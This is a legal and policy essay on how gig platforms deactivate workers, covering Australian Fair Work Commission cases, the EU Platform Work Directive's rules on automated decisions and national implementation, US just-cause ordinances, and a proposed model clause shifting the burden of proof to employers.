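On 4 April 2025 Bandameeda had to deliver an envelope that was slightly too big for the mailbox. The customer's note asked him to leave it at the front door and call on arrival. He said that the door was wide open and that he called out twice. A man inside told him to drop the package there. Bandameeda took two or three steps, put the envelope on a glass table, photographed it and left.

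The customer was out. When the photo arrived, he saw that the driver had been inside his house, and he complained. An Amazon employee asked whether someone else might have been at home, and he said his mother might have been. When Amazon contacted him again for details, he said he had no time for an investigation and asked it to stop.

Amazon suspended Bandameeda at 11.46 a.m. on 7 April for entering a customer's home. It gave him 48 hours to reply and ask for a discussion. Within two hours he sent an apology in imperfect English, with the phone numbers of his wife and a friend who could speak for him. Amazon called neither of them. At 8.56 the next morning, about 21 hours after the first, it sent him a final notice. He wrote again that day, asking to talk to the team, and complained that he was getting automatic replies.

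At the hearing Amazon argued that the driver had never requested a discussion, which Commissioner Allison called "disingenuous". Amazon's only witness was a company lawyer who had taken no part in the decision. He had been "informed" that a team had reviewed the evidence and the driver's history, but did not mention the driver's replies. The final notice did not mention them either, and it arrived so quickly that the Commissioner was not satisfied that a person had considered them. She therefore found that Amazon had not followed the Code.

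Her reasoning avoids the circular problem that Uber drivers faced in Amsterdam in March 2021. Although Bandameeda had no access to Amazon's internal review, he did not need to prove that nobody had read his emails, because Amazon failed to show that anyone had.

The burden of proof mattered less in deciding whether Amazon had a valid reason. Bandameeda admitted going inside, and the photo he had taken for Amazon proved it. The parties disputed whether he had permission. Amazon pointed out that his first email did not mention an invitation and said that no one responded when he called out. The Commissioner accepted that he had difficulty writing in English and found him an honest witness. Amazon had not called the customer as a witness, and the customer's complaint could show that the customer was out but not that no other man was there.

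She also found that Amazon's rules had put Bandameeda in a difficult position. The ban on entering homes was one bullet point in a linked document of about ten pages. Under other rules, he could not leave packages where someone could take them or the weather could damage them, and it was windy. Amazon cited 15 earlier "defect notices" as warnings, but at least two concerned the same matter and Bandameeda had successfully appealed six. Most appeared to be automated messages with generic feedback, so she did not count them as warnings.

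On 16 December, more than eight months after the suspension, the Commission ordered Amazon to restore his access within seven days and pay him for the lost work. The two sides still had to agree on the amount, partly because there was no evidence of the expenses he had avoided by not working. A record of his fuel costs and any other income would have helped.

### Claims that the platforms won

Platforms have won several cases in which they followed the Code. Fair Work Mate's *the Applicant v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026) describes a driver whose account Uber deactivated in September 2025 after four complaints about his conduct. In February 2026 Deputy President Dean found that the deactivation was not unfair, because Uber had sent warnings and preliminary notices and had considered his replies before deciding.

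The driver, who represented himself, tried to appeal, but a Full Bench refused permission on 26 May 2026. An appeal must be in the public interest, and a complaint about the facts must show a significant error. The driver said his case raised general issues for people who represent themselves, but the Full Bench thought it concerned only him. It also refused to admit business records that he could have produced at the first hearing. Workers therefore need all their evidence ready for the first hearing, which is hard without a lawyer.

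In another case, one rider said a driver had asked for payment outside the app, and a second said the driver had cancelled the trip and demanded a bank transfer. According to Fair Work Mate, the Commission dismissed the driver's claim after finding that Uber had followed the Code. It also dismissed a claim from a driver whom Uber deactivated in October 2025, a week after a preliminary notice, following three complaints about his driving. He said the complaints were biased. Fair Work Mate reports that Uber's evidence came from its industrial relations lead, who described how the company handles complaints. So relying on a witness from head office does not always weaken a company's case. Amazon's problem was that its witness could not fill the gaps in its account of the decision.

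The courts offer little more. In November 2026, Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court dismisses Uber driver's challenge to deactivation* reported that a driver's AI-assisted arguments had not shown a jurisdictional error, meaning a mistake about the limits or proper use of the tribunal's legal powers. A court looking for such an error does not simply decide the facts again.

Workers have won other cases in which the platform's procedure was at fault:

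- In *Sajid Saleem Warraich v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd Trading AS Uber* (2025), the Commission found that Uber had not followed the Code and ordered reactivation.
- Uber Eats gave a courier limited information about two complaints, according to Fair Work Mate. The Commission found a breach of the Code and ordered the company to reactivate him.
- The ride-hailing company DiDi removed a 66-year-old driver after a passenger accused him of racist behaviour. Fair Work Mate reports that he won reactivation, although he had applied before DiDi sent its final notice.

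These cases leave out workers who never filed a claim, settled, or dropped their claim once the platform restored the account. They are therefore not a representative sample of deactivations, or even of claims, and the number of wins on each side does not show how often platforms make mistakes.

Case numbers give a rough idea of how many workers apply. Hotak's first application, which he later replaced, was number 38 of 2025 and dates from 9 April. Another driver's application on 25 June was number 134. If the Fair Work Commission numbers these claims in order, workers made about 96 in 11 weeks, or nearly nine a week. By comparison, it received about 370 ordinary unfair dismissal applications a week in the last three months of 2025 (4,841 in total).

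### The passenger-safety objection

Uber argues that the law endangers passengers. *Uber claims gig worker laws are jeopardising passenger safety* (So, 2026) reports that Uber raised concerns with Safe Transport Victoria, a state regulator, in September 2026 after a Commission decision. Uber's basic objection is that passengers who report an assault may not want to testify. If the platform then cannot prove the assault, a dangerous driver may return to work.

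*Anwar Kareem Al Hussein v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025) shows how this could happen. Al Hussein had driven for Uber since 2016. In May 2025 the police asked Uber for information about a complaint about one of his trips. Uber phoned the person who had booked the ride, who said it was for a friend and that the driver had hugged and kissed the friend against her will. Al Hussein denied it. Riders had also complained to Uber about his behaviour in 2016, 2018 and 2019.

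After the preliminary notice he asked for a discussion three times, but nobody from Uber contacted him to hold one. Uber's only witness at the hearing was a senior industrial relations manager, and the passenger did not give evidence. The Commission found that Uber had not established serious misconduct and had not followed the Code, and it ordered his reactivation. The complaint may still have been true, but the evidence was not strong enough to prove a very serious allegation.

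Passengers may stay away because they fear the driver or do not want to describe an assault to strangers, and they gain nothing personally if the platform wins. Even Bandameeda's customer, whose complaint was much less serious, refused to spend more time on it. The *Briginshaw* standard adds to the difficulty because it requires stronger evidence for more serious accusations, including sexual assaults that nobody else saw.

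The law gives platforms several ways to protect passengers without proving an assault. They can suspend a driver immediately, and a suspension of up to seven business days is not unfair if the platform reasonably believes it is necessary for someone's safety. The loss of a licence, or a request from the police or a regulator to remove a driver, may be a valid reason for deactivation. Most importantly, a platform that follows the Code needs only reasonable grounds for believing the complaint, so it can win without calling the passenger as a witness. Uber could also have avoided at least one breach in Al Hussein's case by returning his call. The case is therefore poor evidence that the law forces platforms to take back drivers whom they have good reason to fear.

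The objection is stronger when the platform has made a procedural mistake. Passengers did not cause the mistake, but they may be at risk if it lets a dangerous driver return. The ban on compensation makes the problem worse. In ordinary dismissal cases the Commission can award money when it thinks reinstatement would be inappropriate, but if it refuses reactivation in a deactivation case, the worker gets no lost pay either. Commissioner Allison counted this against Amazon when it argued that it no longer trusted Bandameeda. If there were a real doubt about safety, the Commission would have to choose between restoring the driver's access to passengers and giving an unfairly treated driver nothing.

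Platforms also face pressure to remove drivers quickly. In October 2026, *Uber hits a speed bump over alleged mistreatment of female passengers* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the law firm Slater and Gordon was investigating a possible class action over Uber's response to reports of sexual assault and harassment by drivers. The investigation does not establish that Uber did anything wrong. A platform may fear a lawsuit from passengers if it keeps an accused driver, but may owe only a few months' pay if it wrongly removes one. If drivers had no right to challenge deactivations, removing an accused driver would often be safer for the company, whatever the evidence.

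### Customer complaints and hidden scores

Hotak's case only weakly supports the claim, made in a Transport Workers' Union column in the trade magazine Owner Driver, that his victory was a win against companies "turning more frequently to AI and automation". The dispute was about whether he had threatened passengers with a baseball bat, and he knew the accusation. Most of the other cases also began with a customer's complaint. They show whether a platform can justify a decision, but show much less about what happens when the reason is a score that nobody outside the company understands.

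Where scores appeared, they helped the workers. The Commission cited Hotak's 4.99 rating and Bandameeda's "Fantastic" standing as evidence of good work. Neither driver had to know how the platform calculated these ratings, since it could hardly dispute them.

A driver whom a platform removed for a low score could use another part of the Code, under which failing to meet a performance standard may be a valid reason for removal only if the standard is reasonable and the worker knows about it. An Australian driver who lost an account for falling below a secret cut-off, as may have happened to Normandin in Arizona, could argue that nobody had told him what score he needed. He would not need access to the software to argue this. The argument might still fail, because the Code's list of valid reasons is not exhaustive and the platform could rely on a reason that is not listed.

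Fraud scores are a harder case. A driver does not need advance notice of a fraud threshold to know that fraud is forbidden. Suppose a platform deactivates a driver because of a high score for suspected account sharing. If the platform had not followed the Code, it would have to prove that the driver shared the account, and a score with no known error rate would be weak proof. If it had followed the Code, the Commission would have to decide whether the score gave it reasonable grounds, which the cases about customer complaints do not settle. If the Commission accepted an unexplained score as reasonable grounds, a platform could send every notice on time, have an employee read the driver's reply, and win without anyone knowing how often the score is wrong.

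## Writing presumptions of innocence, privacy and dignity into law

Under the Australian rules, a platform that follows the right procedure can keep a driver off its app even if it cannot prove that the driver did anything wrong. A legislature that wants to require such proof has to do more than declare workers innocent until proven guilty. It must specify what the worker has to show first, what a judge should then assume, what evidence could change the result, and what happens if the employer produces none.

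### The three presumptions as rules

| | Innocence | Privacy | Dignity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the worker proves | The employer ended the work over an accusation, or without giving a reason | The employer monitored the worker | The employer ended the work |
| What the court then assumes | The worker did not commit misconduct or perform poorly | The monitoring was unlawful | The worker was owed reasons, a hearing and a responsible human decision-maker |
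| How the employer can answer | By proving that the accusation is more likely true than not | By proving that it needed the monitoring and had no less intrusive option | By proving an emergency or another good reason to skip a step |
| If the employer produces nothing | The worker gets the work back, with lost pay | The employer cannot use the data | The worker gets a fresh decision or compensation |

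Of the three, only the presumption of innocence is a presumption in the strict sense, in which a court accepts one fact because a party has proved another. It has to apply even when the employer gives no reason for the dismissal. Otherwise employers could avoid it by not stating a reason, which is easy where employment is at will.

Whether monitoring is justified is a judgement about necessity that can't be inferred from another fact. The presumption of privacy therefore works better as a ban with exceptions that the employer has to prove. The GDPR already comes close to this, because a company must be able to show a lawful basis for processing personal data. For some monitoring, such as tracking couriers after work, a ban without exceptions is simpler because the parties can then argue only about whether the tracking happened.

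The presumption of dignity is a set of duties that a statute can impose directly, but a presumption is still useful for enforcing them. An employer can easily claim that a manager read the worker's reply, and the worker cannot check. A court could presume that nobody read it unless the employer produces a record made at the time.

### Privacy and dignity as legal grounds

European law already recognises the rights behind these rules. Article 31 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles workers to conditions that respect their "health, safety and dignity", and Article 30 protects them against unjustified dismissal, but neither article assigns the burden of proof.

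The European Court of Human Rights has given more detailed guidance on privacy. A Romanian company dismissed Bogdan Bărbulescu in 2007 after recording messages he had sent from a work account, including some to his fiancée and brother. In 2017 the court ruled that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life. It said they should have examined whether the employer had warned him, how far the monitoring went, what justified it and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. But in 2019 the court accepted dismissals based on secret filming in a Spanish supermarket, where the manager had good reason to suspect theft and the cameras ran for ten days. An employer can therefore overcome a privacy claim with a specific justification, much as it would rebut a presumption.

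The easiest way around a privacy rule would be to ask workers to agree to monitoring. In *Watching the Clock*, a study of time-tracking technology, Katsabian (2025) argues that workers should not be able to waive privacy and dignity, because the imbalance of power makes individual consent an inadequate safeguard. A courier who needs the income may agree to tracking even if nobody threatens to cut off the work. One courier's consent also affects colleagues. If 90 of 100 couriers let an app read their phones' motion sensors, the 10 who refuse will stand out.

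A rule against waiver limits only what the employer can demand, though it may seem paternalistic to stop adults from agreeing to monitoring they want. A driver who wanted a camera in the car after a frightening trip could still install one, and the employer could still monitor workers if it showed a real need.

Katsabian proposes giving workers' representatives a role in decisions about surveillance. This is harder to arrange on a platform than in a factory. Parekh and Bell report in *EU Platform Work Directive*, a briefing for employers, that Germany's Federal Labour Court held in January 2026 that a delivery area run purely through an app could not have its own works council, the elected body that represents employees in German workplaces. The riders may therefore have no representatives to be consulted.

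### What the Platform Work Directive provides

Under Article 5 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, a person is presumed to be an employee if the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls their work. The platform has to prove otherwise. For contracts already running on 2 December 2026, the presumption covers only the period from that date.

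Employee status can help a dismissed worker because national law usually protects employees better. In Ireland, for example, a 1977 statute treats the dismissal of an employee as unfair unless the employer shows substantial grounds for it. This is close to a presumption of innocence, but a courier would first have to qualify as an employee, and employees generally need a year's service to rely on the statute. Barry Reynolds, an Irish lawyer whom Parekh and Bell quote, expects platforms will often be able to rebut the presumption of employment, for instance where workers do not have to do the job personally.

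Article 7 goes further than a presumption of privacy by banning some uses of data outright. A platform's automated systems may not:

- process data about workers' emotional or psychological state, or about their private conversations;
- collect data about workers who are neither working nor offering to work;
- predict whether they will exercise rights such as joining a union or striking;
- infer characteristics such as health, religion or migration status;
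- identify someone by comparing biometric data, such as a face scan, with a database of other people.

These bans have no exception for consent or business need. Glovo's tracking of riders who had closed the app would clearly break the ban on collecting data outside work. However, the list does not include constant location tracking during a shift, which a platform can still try to justify under the GDPR. Article 7 also allows an app to compare a driver's selfie with that driver's own stored photo, so it does not stop deactivations over failed face checks.

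Articles 9 to 11 come closest to the presumption of dignity. By the first working day, a platform must tell workers which automated systems it uses, the main factors those systems consider, how much each counts, and the grounds for closing an account. It must also give workers free tools to transfer their data, including ratings, and send the data directly to someone else if the worker asks. A driver could have trip records sent to a union without giving a commercial service a login, which often failed in the FareShare trial.

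### Human decisions and token sign-off

Article 10 requires "a human being" to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. This is stricter than the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, which has exceptions for contracts and consent. Read literally, Article 10 forbids software to suspend an account on its own even when someone appears to have stolen the driver's login, so the platform would need a person on duty overnight to approve the suspension.

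Jeremias Adams-Prassl would ban automated termination in every workplace, but he has doubts about a right to a human decision. His doubts are reasonable. A tired reviewer may approve whatever the software recommends, so that the worker gains only a formal sign-off. A reviewer who does think independently may be prejudiced, or may have less information about the case than the software does.

The directive partly addresses this problem by requiring that the people who oversee automated decisions have the training and authority to override them, and by barring the platform from punishing them for doing so. Without that protection, a reviewer who reinstates many drivers may worry about losing their job. But Article 10 sets no minimum for what a reviewer must read and does not require a record of the review. A platform could therefore have one employee approve deactivations all day and argue that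 a human made every decision.

### Reasons, review and trade secrets

Under Article 11, the platform must give written reasons by the day a deactivation takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated reply". The article does not apply that standard to the original reasons, so a platform could send every deactivated worker a vague sentence about "irregular activity" and write a proper explanation only for those who request a review.

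The correction can also be due before the reply to a request for review. A platform has two weeks from the request to reply, but it must correct a decision that infringes the worker's rights within two weeks of adopting that decision. If a platform closes an account on the 1st and the driver requests a review on the 5th, the correction is due by the 15th and the reply by the 19th. National legislators could solve this by counting both periods from the date of the request.

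Some self-employed people get none of these rights to reasons and review, because Article 11 excludes "business users" as defined in a 2019 EU regulation on online marketplaces. These are, broadly, traders who use a platform to sell goods or services directly to consumers. The 2019 regulation gives them a separate right to reasons and a complaints procedure. A freelancer may first have to work out which law applies, while the platform argues for the one that favours it.

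Platforms may also refuse to explain a score because it is a trade secret. Article 21 lets national courts order disclosure of relevant evidence, including confidential information, as long as they have effective ways to protect it. For example, a judge could let only the driver's lawyer see a fraud model's settings. But the article does not prescribe what happens if the platform disobeys or has deleted the evidence. If a court can only repeat its order, the driver may wait for months, as the Dutch litigation against Uber showed.

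Data protection authorities can punish breaches of Articles 7 to 11 with the GDPR's highest level of fine, up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems. A fine of that size may change a company's behaviour, but the money goes to the state, and the dismissed drivers still have to claim their lost earnings.

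### The missing presumption about termination

The directive shifts the burden of proof for only one kind of termination. Article 23 forbids platforms from dismissing people for using their rights under the directive. If a worker establishes facts that suggest this happened, the platform has to prove that it acted on other grounds. A driver who lost her account three days after asking for an explanation of her pay might be able to use this rule.

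Even then, the platform has to prove only its motive. Showing that it closed her account because it honestly believed she had shared it is enough to establish a ground other than retaliation. The platform does not have to prove that she shared the account. Member states also do not have to shift the burden of proof in proceedings where the court investigates the facts itself.

A driver who has never made a request or complaint cannot use Article 23. Suppose a platform accuses him of account sharing, has an employee approve his termination, sends specific reasons on time and answers his request for a review. The platform has then met its duties under Articles 10 and 11. If the court still cannot tell whether he shared the account, the directive has no rule for deciding who wins, because it has no general presumption that an algorithmic termination is unjustified.

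National law has to fill this gap. Article 11 leaves existing dismissal procedures in place, and for employees these often require the employer to prove its reason. A self-employed driver depends mainly on the contract, which may let the platform end the relationship without a reason. Self-employed drivers most need a presumption, but governments may find it hardest to agree on one for them. Article 26 confirms that countries can adopt more favourable rules, but it refers to "platform workers", the directive's term for people with an employment relationship. To protect self-employed drivers too, a country would probably have to rely on its general power over contract law.

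### Which countries met the deadline

*Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that only four member states, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, met the directive's deadline of 2 December 2026. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had complied with parts of it. Simet and Bacciarelli counted three countries on 1 December because Lithuania's parliament voted only that day. The Lithuanian changes start in January, according to 15min's *Nuo sausio*.

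None of the four appears to have added a general presumption about termination. Estonia deliberately did the minimum, and Tähismaa (2026), in *Valitsus*, reports that the minister responsible, Erkki Keldo, promised in August to add no national requirements. Under the Estonian bill, if a worker disputes being self-employed, the platform must prove that they are, and a person must decide whether to block an account.

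Lithuanian politicians spoke more ambitiously. Laurynas Šedvydis, who chairs the parliament's human rights committee, said the country was going slightly beyond the minimum, according to ELTA's *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*, but he did not explain how. Angeloska (2026), in *Skaitmeninių platformų darbuotojams*, an article for the country's Social Democrats, lists rights to an explanation, a review and the correction of violations, all of which the directive already requires.

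Italy's new decree took effect on the day of the deadline (Sky TG24, *Direttiva Rider, dalla subordinazione all'algoritmo*, 2026). It presumes employment until the platform proves otherwise (NT+ Lavoro, *Piattaforme, subordinazione fino a prova contraria*). Weisz reported in July that the draft also banned dismissals decided by an algorithm (*Lavoro su piattaforme digitali, decreto e subordinazione*, 2026). An Italian rider who gains employee status can also use an older and stronger rule, a 1966 law that requires employers to prove a valid reason for dismissal.

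Most other countries were far behind. Simet and Bacciarelli write that eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, and that France's labour minister had admitted France would be late. In Germany, the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, had called for a bill that would make food delivery platforms employ their riders directly. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support this because of the way platforms use subcontractors. If a subcontractor employs the rider but the platform closes the account, each can say that the other made the decision or holds the evidence. The directive requires equal protection for riders employed through subcontractors but leaves each country to decide who is liable.

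Until a country puts the directive into national law, a worker generally cannot sue a private company for breaching it. The worker can ask a court to interpret existing law in line with the directive, or sue the state for the loss, but neither is a quick way to recover an account. Governments may also use the new legislation to reduce protection. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reports that unions fear some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws, although the directive is not a valid ground for doing so.

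### Seattle, New York and the British unions' bill

Some American cities already require companies to prove that a dismissal was justified. Seattle's ordinance for app-based workers, in force since January 2025, covers couriers and many other gig workers, while state law covers rideshare drivers. The company must have a reasonable rule, investigate fairly and show that the worker more likely than not broke the rule. It must also hand over the records it relied on. This is close to a presumption of innocence and, unlike Europe's presumption of employment, applies whether or not the worker is an employee.

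New York City adopted a similar burden of proof for fast-food employees in 2021. A chain with at least 30 restaurants nationwide cannot dismiss an employee who has completed probation unless it proves just cause or a genuine economic reason. It must explain the dismissal in writing within five days, and cannot later rely on a reason it left out. That last rule is a good remedy for boilerplate explanations, because an employer that writes only "policy violation" in the letter will have trouble introducing a detailed accusation at the hearing.

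Britain's Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of unions, published a model bill on AI at work in April 2024. It would make a dismissal unfair if the employer had relied unfairly on a high-risk AI decision, and give workers rights to a personal explanation and human reconsideration. In discrimination cases, the employer would have to prove that its system had not discriminated. The bill has no legal force, and its dismissal rule would lead to disputes over what counts as unfair reliance. The Seattle rule is simpler to apply because the judge decides whether the company has proved that the worker broke its rule.

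### Rules for every workplace

The Platform Work Directive does not protect a warehouse employee whose manager uses the same kind of score as a delivery app. In December 2025 the European Parliament, which cannot introduce legislation itself, asked the European Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management that would cover all workplaces and require humans to make decisions such as dismissals. The Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* mentions guidance on algorithmic management, but guidance would not bind employers or change who has to prove a case in court.

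Parekh and Bell explain that Spain's presumption of employment, introduced in 2021, applies only to delivery work, but the country's duty to be open about algorithms can reach any employer that uses them in employment decisions. Lawmakers evidently found it easier to extend transparency to all employers than to do the same with the presumption.

Simet and Bacciarelli also urge governments to ratify the International Labour Organization's new treaty, which is again about platform work. Like the 1982 convention on dismissal, it will bind only the countries that ratify it.

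### A model clause

A legislature could combine the useful parts of these laws in a short clause. In the version below, "employer" includes a platform and any subcontractor that supplies its workers.

1. An employer that ends, suspends or restricts a person's work must prove a valid reason: misconduct, poor performance or genuine economic need.
2. The court must presume that the person did not commit misconduct or perform poorly. The employer must prove the contrary on the balance of probabilities. An automated score or flag is not sufficient proof by itself.
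3. Poor performance means failing, for reasons within the person's control, to meet a reasonable standard that the employer had disclosed.
4. Before deciding, the employer must send the person the precise allegation and its evidence, and allow seven days for a reply. It may suspend the person during this time if necessary to prevent serious harm.
5. A named individual with authority to reject the allegation must consider the reply and make the decision. Unless the employer produces a record of this made at the time, the court must presume that it did not happen.
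6. The employer may not rely on a reason it did not give, evidence it withheld from the court, or data from monitoring that it cannot justify. The person's consent does not justify monitoring. The court may admit such data if excluding it would put someone at risk of serious harm.
7. If the employer does not prove a valid reason, the court must restore the work and award lost earnings, including for any suspension. It may award compensation instead if restoring the work would endanger others. If the employer proves a valid reason but has breached subsection 4 or 5, the court must award four weeks' earnings.
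8. No contract can remove these rights.

Subsection 1 stops an employer from avoiding the presumption by giving no reason. It also requires proof of an economic reason, since an employer could otherwise describe any dismissal as a cost saving. It would not settle a dispute like the one at Meta, which would need a separate rule on selection for layoff.

The final sentence of subsection 2 stops a court from treating a flag as proof against every worker it identifies just because the flag is usually right. A platform could still use the flag to decide whom to investigate.

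Subsection 6 lets a company keep a trade secret from the worker if the judge can see it, as the Court of Justice allowed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A company that will not show the material even to the judge must prove its case without it. The exception for serious harm lets a judge consider footage of an assault even if recording it broke a privacy rule. Regulators could still fine the employer for the unlawful recording.

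Subsection 7 makes an employer that breaks the procedure pay even a guilty worker. Employers could reasonably object to this, but without some penalty, an employer with strong evidence would have no reason to hold a hearing, and it can't know how strong the evidence is until it has heard the worker's reply. Four weeks' earnings is an arbitrary figure, but it should be large enough to make holding a hearing cheaper than skipping it.

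### Stephen Normandin's case under the clause

When Amazon ended Stephen Normandin's work in 2020, it told him only that his standing had fallen below an acceptable level. Under the clause, Amazon would have had to prove this allegation of poor performance. Because it had not told drivers what level of performance would lead to their losing access, it would have failed under subsection 3 without any need to consider the locked gates.

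Suppose instead that Amazon had told drivers to deliver at least 98% of their packages, and Normandin had delivered 96%. Amazon would have had to send him a list of the missing deliveries before removing him. He could have replied by explaining about the locked gates and his calls for help. Amazon would then have had to prove that he could have completed the deliveries.

Amazon's call records might have confirmed Normandin's account. If Amazon had deleted them and the judge could not decide, a presumption in his favour would have meant that he won. A photograph of the gate would have strengthened his case, but he would not have lost for lack of one.

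Amazon would have proved a valid reason if evidence had shown that the app gave Normandin a working gate code and that other drivers used it at the same hour, because he could then probably have delivered the packages. But he received identical replies to two emails, so Amazon would still have owed him four weeks' earnings unless it had a record showing that someone had considered his explanation.

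The privacy rule would have made little difference, because a delivery company can easily justify recording whether a parcel arrived. It would have mattered more if Amazon had marked him down using, say, location data from his day off.

### Costs for small employers

A restaurant with 12 employees cannot investigate a dismissal the way Amazon can. It may rent scheduling software without knowing how the software calculates a reliability score. New York's law avoids this problem by covering only large chains, but an employee of a small restaurant can lose a job over a bad score just as easily.

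The model clause limits costs because it does not require every employer to audit its software. The restaurant's owner could ignore the score and prove repeated lateness with the time sheets and a short note of a conversation with the employee. To rely on the software, the owner would need a vendor contract that guarantees access to the relevant records. A legislature could require vendors to provide these records, because a small customer has little power to negotiate.

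A small employer could also hold a simpler hearing. A 20-minute meeting and a signed note would satisfy subsection 5 if the owner really considered the worker's reply. Exempting small firms from the burden of proof itself is harder to defend, since it would let them dismiss people on accusations they could not support. It could also encourage platforms to divide their workforce among small subcontractors.

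### Workers who never reach a tribunal

Most dismissed workers will never bring a claim. Some cannot afford to wait months for a hearing, while others do not know their rights or fear losing work on another app. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, which Simet and Bacciarelli cite, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said they were later cleared. These self-reports do not establish an error rate for all deactivations, but they are a reason to check cases that nobody has appealed.

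Subsection 4 helps some of these workers by requiring the employer to find its evidence and hear the worker's reply before it decides. But an employer that expects few claims may ignore the rule. Article 19 of the European Union's directive requires countries to let unions and other suitable organisations bring or support cases for one or more workers. This would spare each driver the work of preparing a claim, but the union would still have to find out who had lost an account.

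Governments could make that easier by collecting figures on deactivations. The directive makes platforms report how many people work for them, their average hours and their average income, but not how many accounts the platforms close. Slovakia's new law also requires platforms to give the labour inspectorate data such as the number of workers and their income and hours, according to Teraz.sk's *Digitálne platformy čakajú prísne pravidlá, prezident podpísal zákon* (2026). Legislators could also require platforms to report how many accounts they deactivate, why, and how many of those deactivations they later reverse.

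Inspectors could then check a random sample of closed accounts without waiting for complaints. Suppose a platform closes 6,000 accounts in a year, about as many as Foodinho did in 2022, and an inspector examines 100 of the files. If 30 contain no evidence beyond an automated score, the platform has probably closed between about 1,300 and 2,400 accounts on a score alone. The inspector could order it to review all 6,000 and restore every account for which it has no other evidence, including those of drivers who never complained.
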